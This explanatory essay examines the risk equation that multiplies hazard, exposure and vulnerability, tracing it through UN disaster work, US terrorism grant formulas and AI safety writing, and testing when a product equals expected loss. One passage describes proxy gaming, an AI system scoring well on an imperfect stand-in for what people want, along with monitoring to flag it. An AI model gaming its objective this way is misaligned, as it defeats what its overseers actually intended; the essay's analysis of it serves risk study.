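# Assumptions in risk equations that multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability

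## The equation and its terms

Disaster planners, security agencies and AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, often write risk as a product of several factors. The best-known version is:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a river that floods. Exposure is how far people, property or systems come into contact with it. Vulnerability is how much of the possible harm they suffer when the hazard reaches them. An empty flood plain carries little risk, and so does a crowded one where every house stands on stilts. An equation that calculates risk by multiplying factors such as these has a product form.

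Planners like the equation because it breaks a general concern into specific things they can change. The United Nations has used a version to compare countries, the US government has used one to allocate grants, and AI safety researchers have used one to divide their field into parts. How reliable the equation is for these purposes depends on what the multiplication signs mean, and its users have not agreed on that.

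### The terms on a slippery floor

In the chapter *Safety Engineering* of the 2024 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks explains the terms with the example of a wet floor. The floor is the hazard, and the "hazard" term in the equation combines its probability and severity. Probability is higher when the floor is more slippery, because a person walking on it is more likely to fall. Severity is how harmful the hazard is in itself, regardless of whom it affects. For example, marble is worse to land on than carpet. Exposure increases when more people cross the floor or when it stays wet for longer. Vulnerability depends on characteristics of the person who falls, such as age and bone density.

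| | Mostly about the hazard | Mostly about those at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Matters before the accident | Probability: how slippery the floor is | Exposure: how many people cross, and how long the floor stays wet |
| Matters during the accident | Severity: marble or carpet | Vulnerability: age, bone density |

The probability in the table is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Hendrycks points out that it "already assumes that they are walking on the floor". In symbols,

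P(fall | crossing) = P(fall and crossing) / P(crossing).

A conditional factor is one that an analyst estimates given the values of the factors before it. If half the visitors to a building cross a wet patch, and 1 in 100 of those who cross it fall, the conditional probability of a fall is 1%, while the chance that any one visitor falls there is 0.5%. Vulnerability is also conditional, since it describes the harm once someone has fallen.

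Expected loss is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose 200 people cross a wet marble lobby in a day and each has a 1% chance of falling. Suppose also that a fall costs $5,000 in medical care for the frailest visitor, and that visitors on average suffer a fifth of that. The lobby can expect two falls at $1,000 each:

200 × 0.01 × $5,000 × 0.2 = $2,000.

The $2,000 is an average over many days, including some when nobody falls and others when somebody breaks a hip, and it may not equal the loss on any one of them.

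Hendrycks uses "severity" in two senses in the textbook. He begins with a shorter equation, risk as probability times severity, and illustrates it with a volcano: if nobody lives nearby, the severity of an eruption is low. Severity in this equation includes exposure, whereas the four-factor equation has a separate term for exposure. Anyone who uses a severity estimate from the shorter equation in the four-factor one will count exposure twice.

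### From earthquakes to terrorism

The equation came out of United Nations disaster work in the 1970s. In July 1979 the Office of the UN Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) called scientists and planners to Geneva to agree on terms. Their report, *Natural disasters and vulnerability analysis* (UNDRO, 1980), describes two earlier formulas that used "vulnerability" differently. UNDRO's own studies had multiplied "natural hazard risk" by "damage probability" and called the result vulnerability. At UNESCO, E. M. Fournier d'Albe had multiplied seismic hazard, vulnerability and value, and called the result risk.

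The group settled on definitions close to those still in use. It defined natural hazard as the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon occurs in a given area and period, and vulnerability as the degree of loss from a phenomenon of a given magnitude, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). "Elements at risk" covered people, buildings and economic activity, roughly what later writers call exposure. Risk was the expected number of deaths and injuries, plus property damage and economic disruption.

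The short product that people quote today condenses that definition, only part of which was a multiplication. UNDRO defined risk as the product of the elements at risk and specific risk, which it described more loosely as "a function of both natural hazard and vulnerability". A technical annex expressed that function as an integral over events of every magnitude, then simplified it because there was too little data for the full calculation.

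Later UN work dropped the intermediate step. PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk*, the UN disaster office's introduction to the subject, presents risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Dao and Peduzzi (2004), in *Global evaluation of human risk and vulnerability to natural hazards*, describe using a similar product to build the Disaster Risk Index, which the UN Development Programme used to compare countries. They multiplied the frequency of a hazard (events per year) by the population living in the affected area (people per event) and by vulnerability (a number without units), which gives risk in deaths per year.

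Dao and Peduzzi called the product a hypothesis, and they partly tested it. Their first measure of vulnerability could not test it, because they calculated vulnerability by dividing recorded deaths by the number of people exposed, and multiplying that quotient by exposure always gives back the recorded deaths. They then replaced the quotient with social and economic indicators and used regression to estimate the exponents. If deaths rose in strict proportion to exposure, the exponent on exposure would be 1. For the years 1980 to 2000 they found 0.63 for cyclones, 0.78 for floods, and 1.26 for both droughts and earthquakes. With the cyclone exponent, a country with twice the exposure of an otherwise similar one had about 55% more deaths, where a strict product would give 100% more. Dao and Peduzzi therefore had to modify the simple product to fit the data, though the data were rough and compared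 only countries, and they warned against using the models to predict anything.

Other disaster researchers treat the multiplication as shorthand rather than a literal calculation. In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, a chapter of their book *At Risk*, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues write R = H × V and call it a "pseudo-equation", a convenient way to show how risk, hazard and vulnerability relate. They also define vulnerability much more broadly than UNDRO does, to include people's capacity to anticipate a hazard, cope with it, resist it and recover from it. By this definition, a family with savings and insurance is less vulnerable than a poor family in an identical house.

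The US Department of Homeland Security reached a product by a different road. Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security’s Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007) traces three stages in how the federal government measured risk when it gave states money to prepare for terrorism. Up to fiscal year 2003, risk simply meant population. For the next two years it was a sum of threat, critical infrastructure and population density. Complaints followed the 2004 grants, which gave Wyoming about $28 a head and New York about $4. From fiscal year 2006 the department multiplied:

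Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In this threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. For example, if the attack is pouring oil on the lobby floor, threat is the chance that someone tries it, vulnerability is the chance that they get past the guard and the cleaner, and consequence is the cost of the injuries. Vulnerability is now a probability, whereas for UNDRO it was a degree of loss, and the number and frailty of the people in the lobby are now counted under consequence.

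Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in the RAND study *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, urged the US Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk consistently as expected annual consequences, which would make the formula strictly an expected loss. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, from a training course run by the US emergency management agency, is less strict. It defines risk as a function of the three variables and presents their product as one widely used option. The department applied the formula even more loosely in its 2007 grants. It could not tell how vulnerability differed from place to place, so it gave every place a value of one. As *Towards a Unified Homeland Security Strategy* observes, this treated all assets as equally vulnerable in decisions about how to spend money on reducing vulnerability. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach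 to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the department's general concept of risk separately from its many implementations.

### Two versions in AI safety

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought the disaster equation into AI safety. Their subject is existential risk, or x-risk: risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They wanted to give AI researchers the working vocabulary of older safety fields, and they took their definition of a hazard partly from a 2008 guide to emergency management terms published by FEMA. Their version reads:

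Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika call this equation "notional". "Hazard" stands for the hazard's severity and prevalence, and the "×" sign, they write, "merely indicates interaction", meaning that the effect of changing one factor depends on the level of another. In the lobby example, when the chance of falling is 1%, halving the number of people who cross saves $1,000 a day. If a rubber mat has already cut that chance to 0.1%, the expected loss is only $200 a day, and halving the crossings saves $100. Multiplication produces this pattern, but so do many other formulas, and they don't commit to a particular one.

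Their equation describes one hazard at a time. To combine several, they suggest weighting each by its probability, which gives an expected risk. They don't explain how this probability differs from the prevalence already included in "Hazard". That would be a problem for anyone trying to calculate a risk, but it hardly matters if the equation is read as loosely as they asked. Their examples all concern what to change to reduce risk. To reduce the risk from a chemical plant leak, for instance, a firm can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

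The textbook version looks more like mathematics. Hendrycks cites the 2022 paper for exposure and vulnerability, separates probability from severity, and adds up the results over hazardous events, each labelled h:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

In *Safety Engineering*, Hendrycks explains that the equation is meant to convey that raising any factor raises the risk and lowering any factor lowers it, and is not meant to be mathematically rigorous. Hendrycks adds the stronger property that reducing any one factor to zero reduces the risk from that hazard to zero, however large the other factors are.

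Many formulas have both properties. If exposure were replaced with its square root, both would still hold, but halving the number of people in the lobby would cut the risk by about 29% instead of 50%. A planner can therefore learn from the equation's stated meaning which way to change each term, but not how much each change would reduce the risk. Hendrycks also does not expect anyone to reach zero in practice, warning a few pages earlier in the same chapter that "in the real world, risk is never zero" and recommending a negligible risk as the goal, for example less than a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century.

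### Research areas and factors

Both works use the equation to organise AI safety research, matching each area to the factor it reduces. Hendrycks and Mazeika name four areas. Robustness research helps AI systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people spot hazards such as malicious use or hidden functions in a model. Alignment research tries to make the systems themselves less hazardous, for instance more honest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety deals with the wider setting, including malicious applications of AI and poor collective judgement. The textbook keeps the first two names and calls the third control.

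| Research area | Hendrycks and Mazeika | *Safety Engineering* |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Vulnerability, specifically of AIs to adversarial attack |
| Monitoring | Exposure | Exposure, by detecting hazards and avoiding them |
| Alignment (control in the textbook) | Hazard: the prevalence and severity of hazards inherent in the model | Hazard: the probability and severity of potential damage |
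| Systemic safety | All three factors | No single factor; acts on the environment around the AI |

The two works differ on the last row, systemic safety. For Hendrycks and Mazeika, it lowers vulnerability, exposure and hazard together. In the textbook, it is separate from the three areas that concern the design of AI systems, and it aims to remove or reduce hazards that the AI would otherwise encounter. Hendrycks gives the example of better information security, which makes it harder for a malicious actor to obtain a lethal autonomous weapon.

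The textbook also works through a single hazard, proxy gaming, in which an AI system learns to score well on an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers can reduce exposure by watching for signs of gaming and flagging them early. They can reduce the hazard by giving the system a better goal, or by limiting its power so that a mistake does less damage. They can reduce vulnerability by making the proxy more accurate or the system more robust, and society can reduce it by depending less on AI. Hendrycks concludes from the general scheme that it is crucial to pursue robustness, monitoring and control together rather than rely on one of them. He is therefore using the equation to advise on how to divide effort, as well as to name the parts of risk.

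### What a reader might assume

Someone who meets the equation without its caveats could take four assumptions from it.

- The factors are independent, so a planner can estimate or change one and leave the rest as they were. The UN disaster office's 2009 definition of vulnerability, which Florida International University's *The R (Emergency/Disaster/Catastrophe/Risk)* reproduces, encourages this by calling vulnerability "independent of its exposure". Hendrycks and Mazeika lean the other way about hazards, which they describe as "neither isolated nor independent".
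- Risk vanishes when any factor reaches zero. Hendrycks states this outright for a single hazard. Wisner and colleagues hold that there is no disaster without both a hazard and vulnerability, though they call zero vulnerability theoretical. In security, written testimony from RAND takes the same line: terrorism risk exists only where a capable and willing attacker, a vulnerable target and consequences that people care about come together.
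- Total risk is the sum of the risks from separate hazards. Hendrycks adds up the estimates for "each independent hazard". Dao and Peduzzi cautioned that hazards in combination may multiply each other's effects.
- The listed factors are all there is. PreventionWeb follows its three-factor product with a reminder that a society's capacity to protect itself also counts, and both AI safety works offer an extended version that divides by the ability to cope.

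## When a product of factors equals the expected loss

A product of factors can equal the expected loss exactly, even when the factors are not independent. The proof has two steps and requires little more than the definition of an average.

### Deriving the product

Take a town beside a river, and let h stand for each kind of flood that could happen there in a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the town has at most one flood a year. An analyst can find the average loss for each kind of flood, weight it by the flood's probability and add up the results:

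Expected loss = Σ P(h) × E[loss | h]

Here E[loss | h] means the average loss in years when flood h happens. Years without a flood add nothing.

The next step splits each flood into two cases, depending on whether the water reaches any houses:

E[loss | h] = P(contact | h) × E[loss | h and contact] + P(no contact | h) × E[loss | h and no contact]

If a flood that reaches no houses does no damage, the second half is zero. That leaves:

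Expected loss = Σ P(h) × P(contact | h) × E[loss | h and contact]

Suppose minor floods have a 10% chance each year, reach houses 20% of the time and then cost $1 million on average. Major floods have a 1% chance, reach houses 90% of the time and then cost $20 million. The expected loss per year is:

(0.10 × 0.20 × $1 million) + (0.01 × 0.90 × $20 million) = $20,000 + $180,000 = $200,000

These factors are far from independent, since larger floods are rarer, more likely to reach houses and more destructive when they do. The product still equals the expected loss exactly, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it.

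Willis and colleagues built the security formula the same way in their RAND study. Vulnerability is conditional on an attack, and consequence is conditional on an attack that causes damage, so multiplying both by threat gives the unconditional expected damage.

### Where independence enters

Independence matters when somebody estimates the factors separately and then multiplies the averages. In the same town, the chance of a flood of either kind is 11%, and about 26% of floods reach houses. The average flood would cost about $2.7 million if it reached the houses, with minor floods counting ten times as heavily in that average because they are ten times as common. Multiplying the three numbers gives an expected loss of about $79,000 a year, well under half the true figure.

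The engineer mistakenly averaged over all floods, but only those that reach houses do damage. Major floods are 1 in 11 of all floods but nearly a third of those that reach houses. The average cost of a flood that reaches houses is about $6.9 million, and using that figure brings the product back to $200,000.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, prove a similar formula for AI systems that can act without waiting for a person's approval:

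Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the size of the loss, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that harm happens only after a failure and that a failure is equally likely at every level of automation. The first assumption serves the same purpose as assuming that dry houses lose nothing.

The multiplication doesn't need the assumption about automation, since they could have written the first factor as P(F | A). They need it for their further claim that a firm can work on failures and on oversight independently. They acknowledge that it may not hold, because firms may test their most automated systems more thoroughly, and those systems may also handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, drops the assumption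 and conditions every factor on the whole system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. It also separately calculates the harm that can occur without a failure, such as when a system works as intended but still hurts someone, or when a person misuses it.

An expected loss is an average, so nobody can work out its factors from a single disaster. Srivastava and Sah try to do this with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They set the loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and infer that P(F), the chance of failure, was about 98%. But the firm could have lost the same $440 million even if the chance had been 1 in 1,000.

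Adding expected losses from different sources doesn't require independence either, as Srivastava points out, provided that no loss is counted twice. Willis and colleagues would add expected damage across attacks and targets only if the risks were independent, because a nuclear attack on a city would change the risk to every other target nearby. Their example seems to be mainly a problem of double counting, since a second attack cannot destroy a stadium that the first has already destroyed. If the estimate for each attack allows for this, the expected losses add up correctly. The chance of a very bad year, however, does depend on whether losses tend to occur together.

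### Interaction, correlation and feedback

People who say that the factors in a risk equation "depend on each other" may mean any of three things. The wet lobby example from the previous section can illustrate all three.

The rubber mat example showed interaction, which means that the effect of changing one factor depends on the level of another. Every product has this property, even when its factors are statistically independent, and multiplying the factors already accounts for it.

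When two factors are correlated, multiplying their averages gives the wrong expected loss. Suppose that half of all days are rainy. On rainy days 300 people come into the lobby to shelter, and each has a 2% chance of falling. On dry days 100 people come in and nobody falls. The lobby then averages 200 crossings a day, and the chance of a fall per crossing, averaged over days, is 1%. Multiplying these averages gives two falls a day, but the true average is three. At $1,000 a fall, the expected loss is therefore estimated at $2,000 a day instead of $3,000. If rain kept people at home instead, so that 100 came on rainy days and 300 on dry ones, the two averages would be unchanged but the true average would be one fall a day, so the estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

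Conditional factors solve this problem. In the lobby where people shelter from the rain, three falls in 200 crossings is a rate of 1.5% per crossing, so 200 × 0.015 × $1,000 gives the correct loss of $3,000.

Feedback means that changing one factor causes another to change. Suppose the manager lays a mat that cuts the rate of falls from 1.5% to 0.75%. The expected loss drops to $1,500 a day if daily crossings stay at 200, but only to $2,250 if people hear that the floor is safe and crossings rise to 300. A careful estimate of the old conditional factors could not have revealed this, because the manager's decision changed the conditions. The National Academies committee made the same distinction when explaining why the security formula was inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. It said that analysts can in principle capture dependence by estimating conditional factors and multiplying them,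 but that a product cannot represent feedback so simply. Srivastava gives an example from AI misuse, where the number of attempts responds to the system and its safeguards, so an estimate holds only for the version and the level of effort tested.

Two factors can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Salvaña (2025), in *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction*, models cyclone damage in the Philippines and assumes that property value is independent of hazard strength because neither influences the other. That is a good reason to expect no feedback, but expensive property could still be concentrated where storms are strong, for example because cities grew up around harbours. The assumption probably causes little error in Salvaña's model, which multiplies the factors at each location before adding up the results. It would cause more error in a calculation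 that multiplied a country's average wind by its total property value.

### Vulnerability as a curve

So far each flood has been either minor or major, but real floods come in every size, and the damage depends on the size. Vulnerability is therefore a curve, with a different value for each intensity of the hazard. The National Academies committee illustrated this with the steps of a flood risk assessment, each of which takes the result of the one before:

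| Step | What analysts estimate | Given what | A deeper uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood frequency | Yearly chance of each river discharge (volume of water over time) | The river's past record | Development upstream and climate change |
| River hydraulics | Height of the river | The discharge | The channel may shift in an extreme flood |
| Levee performance | Chance that the levee holds | The height of the river | Nobody knows how well the levee will be maintained |
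| Consequences | Property losses | The extent of the flood | Better protection may encourage building on the flood plain |

The levee step gives one vulnerability curve, which shows the chance that the levee fails at each river height. An engineer can estimate the hazard correctly and still get this curve wrong. During Hurricane Katrina, water overtopped some New Orleans levees, as their designers would have expected from a surge that high. Others collapsed at water levels lower than they were built for, because the soil under them was weaker than the engineers had thought.

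The losses depend on a curve too. A European Commission database, *Global flood depth-damage functions*, collects curves that relate the depth of water to the damage for different types of asset and land use, partly because many regions have no curves of their own. For cyclones, Salvaña describes a widely used formula that the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel proposed in 2011:

Fraction of value lost = v³ / (1 + v³), where v = (wind speed − threshold) / (half-loss speed − threshold)

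The loss is zero below the threshold and 50% at the half-loss speed. If the threshold is 25 metres per second and the half-loss speed is 75, a wind of 50 metres per second destroys about 11% of a building's value.

Because the curve is not a straight line, an analyst has to calculate the loss for each event before taking an average. If half of all storms bring winds of 25 metres per second and half bring 75, the curve gives a loss of 11% at the average wind of 50. But the weaker storms do no damage and the stronger ones destroy half the value, so the average loss is 25%. The product of wind, property value and vulnerability gives the correct loss for each storm, but using the average wind in that product does not give the average loss.

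Practical tools therefore tend to describe risk as a product but calculate it as a sum. *Impact and risk*, part of the documentation for a risk tool from the World Bank's disaster facility (GFDRR), gives risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The tool then calculates the impact of floods of several sizes and plots each impact against the yearly chance of a flood at least that large. The area under the curve is the expected annual impact. Since the tool has only a few points on the curve, it estimates this area by averaging the total areas of two sets of rectangles, one below the curve and one above it.

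The gap between the two areas can be large. Suppose a flood that happens about once in 10 years costs $1 million, a once-in-100-years flood costs $10 million and a once-in-1,000-years flood costs $50 million. If we ignore smaller and larger floods, the rectangles below the curve add up to $230,000 a year and those above it add up to $1.4 million a year. The midpoint is $815,000, but most of its apparent precision comes from choosing to average the two totals.

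The estimates themselves are also uncertain. The National Academies committee judged that the US government's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were near the state of the art and well suited to near-term decisions. Researchers had tested the models against real events, and people had used this kind of calculation for floods since nineteenth-century forecasts on the Thames. Even so, the committee wrote that uncertainties of a factor of 3 to 10 or more were not unusual in mature risk assessments. Deaths are particularly hard to predict because only about 20 US river floods had killed ten or more people between 1900 and the time of the review.

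### Units and double counting

A correct derivation can still give a wrong answer if its inputs measure the wrong things. Only one factor should be in units of loss, such as dollars or deaths. The rest should be probabilities, fractions, or counts whose units cancel out.

The standard method in insurance models is to multiply the money at risk by a damage fraction between 0 and 1, which gives a loss in dollars. *NatPar* (2026), a study of frost insurance, calculates the loss in a region this way, using a curve that relates the damage fraction to the lowest temperature. If an analyst also expressed the severity of the frost in dollars, the result would be in dollars squared, which doesn't measure anything.

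The severity figure must also not already account for vulnerability. In the lobby example, a fall costs $5,000 for the frailest visitor and a fifth of that on average. If someone enters the average cost of $1,000 as severity and still multiplies by a fifth for vulnerability, the expected loss comes out at $400 a day instead of $2,000, because both factors now reflect that most visitors are sturdier than the frailest one.

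*Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) avoids the problem by not making severity a separate factor. Risk is the probability of an impact, times the number of people exposed, times the fraction of them who are affected. That fraction depends on severity, so severity enters the calculation once, through the vulnerability curve. Willis and colleagues instead limit vulnerability to whether an attack causes damage and include the amount of damage in consequence.

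A recent formula for AI agents shows how easily the terms could slip. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the way banks estimate credit losses:

Expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

Blast radius is how much the agent's action can reach, for example the dollars in the accounts it controls. Severity depends on how likely people are to detect the harm and, if they do, to be able to undo it. If they catch 80% of harmful transfers and reverse 75% of those, they recover 60%, and severity is 40%. As long as severity is a fraction like this, the product equals the expected loss. But the same work also includes the slogan "severity ≈ reversibility × blast radius". That broader kind of severity already includes blast radius, so using it in the formula would count blast radius twice.

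Probabilities have units of a sort as well, since each applies to a stated period or number of attempts. The agent formula starts with h, the chance of a harmful action at each step, and converts it to the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps:

1 − (1 − h)^T

An agent with a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step has about a 9.5% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps and about an 18% chance in 200. Doubling the number of steps gives slightly less than twice the probability, though *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes the growth as faster than proportional.

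### Why multiplying scores doesn't work

Many organisations have no probabilities or dollar figures to multiply, so they rate each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. These ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Any other increasing set of numbers would represent the same judgements equally well.

Experts might rate risk A as very unlikely but catastrophic, and risk B as moderately likely with minor damage. On the usual scale of 1 to 5, A scores 1 × 5 = 5 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6, so B ranks higher. If the five levels are relabeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, A scores 1 × 16 = 16 and B scores 4 × 2 = 8, so A ranks higher.

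| | Likelihood | Damage | Product of scores | Product after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
| Risk B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Risk A is now twice as high as B, although the experts' judgments have not changed. This cannot happen with real measurements such as dollars, because converting the losses to euros multiplies every product by the same number and does not change their order. If each step on the experts' scale stood for a doubling, only the relabelled products would be meaningful.

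Sorting numbers into categories can also distort a ranking. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, borrows an example from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox and colleagues, in which two biological agents are scored from 1 to 6 on three properties. The first agent scores 3, 3 and 6, and the second scores 4, 4 and 4. Both 3 and 4 count as "medium" and 6 counts as "high", so the first agent looks worse, with two mediums and a high against three mediums. The agents are equal, at 12 each, if risk is the sum of the scores, but the second is worse, at 64 against 54, if risk is the product.

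Engineers have argued for years about multiplying ratings, because a common method of ranking possible product faults relies on it. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings into a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. Wheeler (2011), a statistician, explained the method's flaws in a column for the trade magazine Quality Digest. One of Wheeler's clients had tried to simplify the method by using only four ratings, 1, 3, 6 and 9. These can be combined in 64 ways but give only 16 different priority numbers, so faults with little in common end up with the same priority. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* likewise concludes that the method is "seriously flawed from a technical perspective", though well documented and easy to apply.

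Disaster indexes can have the same weakness, but it is less obvious because a score with decimal places can look like a measurement. *Health Vulnerability Index for Disaster Risk Reduction* multiplies a new index of health vulnerability by existing indexes of hazard and exposure. The resulting ranking of countries may depend on the scales chosen for the indexes, unless zero on each index means none of the factor and twice the score means twice as much of it.

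Rozell recommends a very simple calculation with real numbers, alongside expert judgement, even when time is short. Srivastava offers a way to include harms that nobody can price, such as damage to a reputation. An analyst can define levels of harm in words and estimate the chance of reaching a given level:

P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × P(at least level k | harm and failure)

Every factor in this product is a probability, so the multiplication is valid, and the result is the probability of an outcome at least that bad.

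### Testing the product on deaths by country

The derivation doesn't show whether vulnerability stays the same as exposure rises, so that one question has to be answered with data. Deaths always equal the number of people exposed times the deaths per person exposed. But a planner who expects twice the deaths when exposure doubles is assuming that the deaths per person exposed stay the same.

Peduzzi, Dao and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing global exposure and vulnerability towards natural hazards*, tested this with a refined version of the Disaster Risk Index. They again gave each term in the product its own exponent:

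Deaths = C × (exposure)^α × (V₁)^α₁ × (V₂)^α₂ × …

Exposure is the average number of people in the affected areas each year, the V terms are social and economic indicators, and C is a constant. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ordinary linear regression can estimate the exponents. The data were deaths by country from 1980 to 2000. As before, an α of 1 would mean strict proportionality.

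| Hazard | Variation explained (R²) | Exponent on exposure (standard error) | Predicted deaths if exposure doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | 0.81 | 0.621 (0.067) | × 1.54 |
| Floods | 0.73 | 0.905 (0.057) | × 1.87 |
| Earthquakes | 0.74 | 1.097 (0.126) | × 2.14 |
| Droughts | 0.70 | 1.373 (0.408) | × 2.59 |

Only the cyclone exponent, estimated from 34 countries, is clearly different from 1, at more than five standard errors below it. The others are all within two standard errors of 1, including the flood exponent, which comes from 90 countries and is fairly precise. The drought exponent is so uncertain that it could easily be 1 or 2. The flood and earthquake exponents are both closer to 1 than in the 2004 results in the previous section, so the simple product now looks better, at least for those hazards.

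For cyclones, a country with twice the exposure of an otherwise similar one has about 23% fewer deaths per person exposed. One possible reason is that countries with frequent cyclones get better at dealing with them. Cuba evacuates people before a storm arrives, and its death toll was so far below the model's prediction that Peduzzi and colleagues classed it as an outlier. By the model's estimates, a country with twice the income per head of an otherwise similar one also has about 31% fewer cyclone deaths and 38% fewer flood deaths.

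Errors in the exposure figures could also have lowered the exponent. Random error widens the spread of the exposure figures but not of the deaths, which makes the fitted line too flat. But this probably does not explain the whole gap. The published figures imply that exposure accounts for about 74% of the variation in cyclone deaths that wealth and cropland leave unexplained. If random error in exposure were the only fault, the true exponent could be at most about 0.84 (0.621 / 0.74).

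The good fit partly results from choices Peduzzi and colleagues made. They left out Honduras and Nicaragua, where Hurricane Mitch killed far more people in 1998 than the model predicted, because Mitch was so much more intense than other hurricanes. The model counts everyone in the path of winds above 42.5 metres per second as equally exposed, so it could not account for the difference in intensity. They also started with 32 indicators and kept the five that fitted best, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. To get a single figure for each country, they gave more weight to wealth and exposure in years with more deaths, so these inputs depended partly on the deaths the model was meant to explain.

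They again warned against using the model to predict deaths. It underestimated the deaths from the 2003 earthquake in Bam, Iran, and the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, though it had put both countries in a very high risk category. The number of deaths can depend heavily on the time of day an earthquake strikes, which a national average cannot reflect.

*Evaluating the disaster risk model of Myanmar* suggests that the vulnerability term can be a weaker point than the multiplication. In its analysis of how many people disasters affected in 71 districts, a single composite vulnerability index had no statistically significant effect, but several of the index's components did when entered separately. A high share of unpaid family workers, a sign of economic insecurity, was associated with 52% more people affected, and education and conflict were also significant. Flood risk was the only hazard that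 stood out, with 44% more people affected where it was higher.

The study recommends this kind of regression over the standard index. But the regression also multiplies factors, since its prediction is a baseline multiplied by a ratio for each effect. The evidence therefore counts against the composite score but not against the product form.

The same indicators do not necessarily matter everywhere. *Socioeconomic predictors of vulnerability to flood-induced displacement* estimates how vulnerable people were to having to leave their homes in 303 recent floods in 72 countries. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, even within one country. Income per head, which is useful for predicting differences in deaths between countries, was relatively unimportant. Population density was the most important factor within countries, though the models explained at most 31% of the variation. Density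 also affects how many people a flood reaches, so exposure and vulnerability probably vary together. Multiplying the number of people exposed by a national average for vulnerability does not account for this.

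## Factors and hazards that rise and fall together

Multiplying the averages of two correlated factors gives the wrong expected loss, and a short formula gives the size of the error. For any two quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E[X] is the average of X. The last term is the covariance, which is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]). It is positive if X and Y tend to be above their averages at the same time, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. In the lobby where people sheltered from the rain, the covariance between crossings and the chance of falling was one fall a day. That is the gap between the estimate of two falls and the true average of three.

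### How correlation can reverse a ranking

Suppose a farm has a stormy season and a calm season of equal length. The chance of a storm is 0.9 in the stormy season and 0.1 in the calm one. A storm destroys 0.9 of the crop if it is ripe and 0.1 if it is newly sown, and the crop is ripe in one season and newly sown in the other. Hazard and vulnerability both average 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25. The true average loss depends on when the crop ripens:

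| | Loss in stormy season | Loss in calm season | True average | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe in stormy season | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Ripe in calm season | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The covariance is +0.16 in the top row and −0.16 in the bottom row, so the true losses are 64% above and 64% below the estimate, respectively.

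Suppose a ministry can afford to protect only one of two farms. The first is the farm whose crop ripens in the stormy season. On the second, hazard and vulnerability each average 0.55 and vary independently, so its expected loss is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. If the ministry multiplies averages, it estimates a loss of 0.25 for the first farm and 0.30 for the second, so it protects the second. But the first farm's true expected loss is 0.41. With the same seasonal swings, a correlation of only about one third between hazard and vulnerability would still make the first farm riskier.

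A conditional factor, in this case the average vulnerability at the time of a storm, would have prevented the mistake. Nine out of ten storms on the first farm come in the stormy season, so this average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying it by the average hazard of 0.5 gives 0.41.

The error also depends on how much the factors vary. If hazard and vulnerability moved only between 0.45 and 0.55, the true loss could be at most 0.2525, close enough to the 0.25 given by multiplying the averages that the correlation could be ignored. Adding factors that vary in step with the others increases the error. If exposure also varied between 0.9 and 0.1 in step with the other two, the product of the averages would be 0.125 and the true value 0.365, almost three times as high.

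### The argument over terrorism

A terrorist can delay an attack until a guard leaves, whereas the timing of a storm does not depend on whether a crop is ripe. Threat and vulnerability are therefore likely to be correlated in security, and the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula has drawn more criticism on this point than its counterpart in disaster planning.

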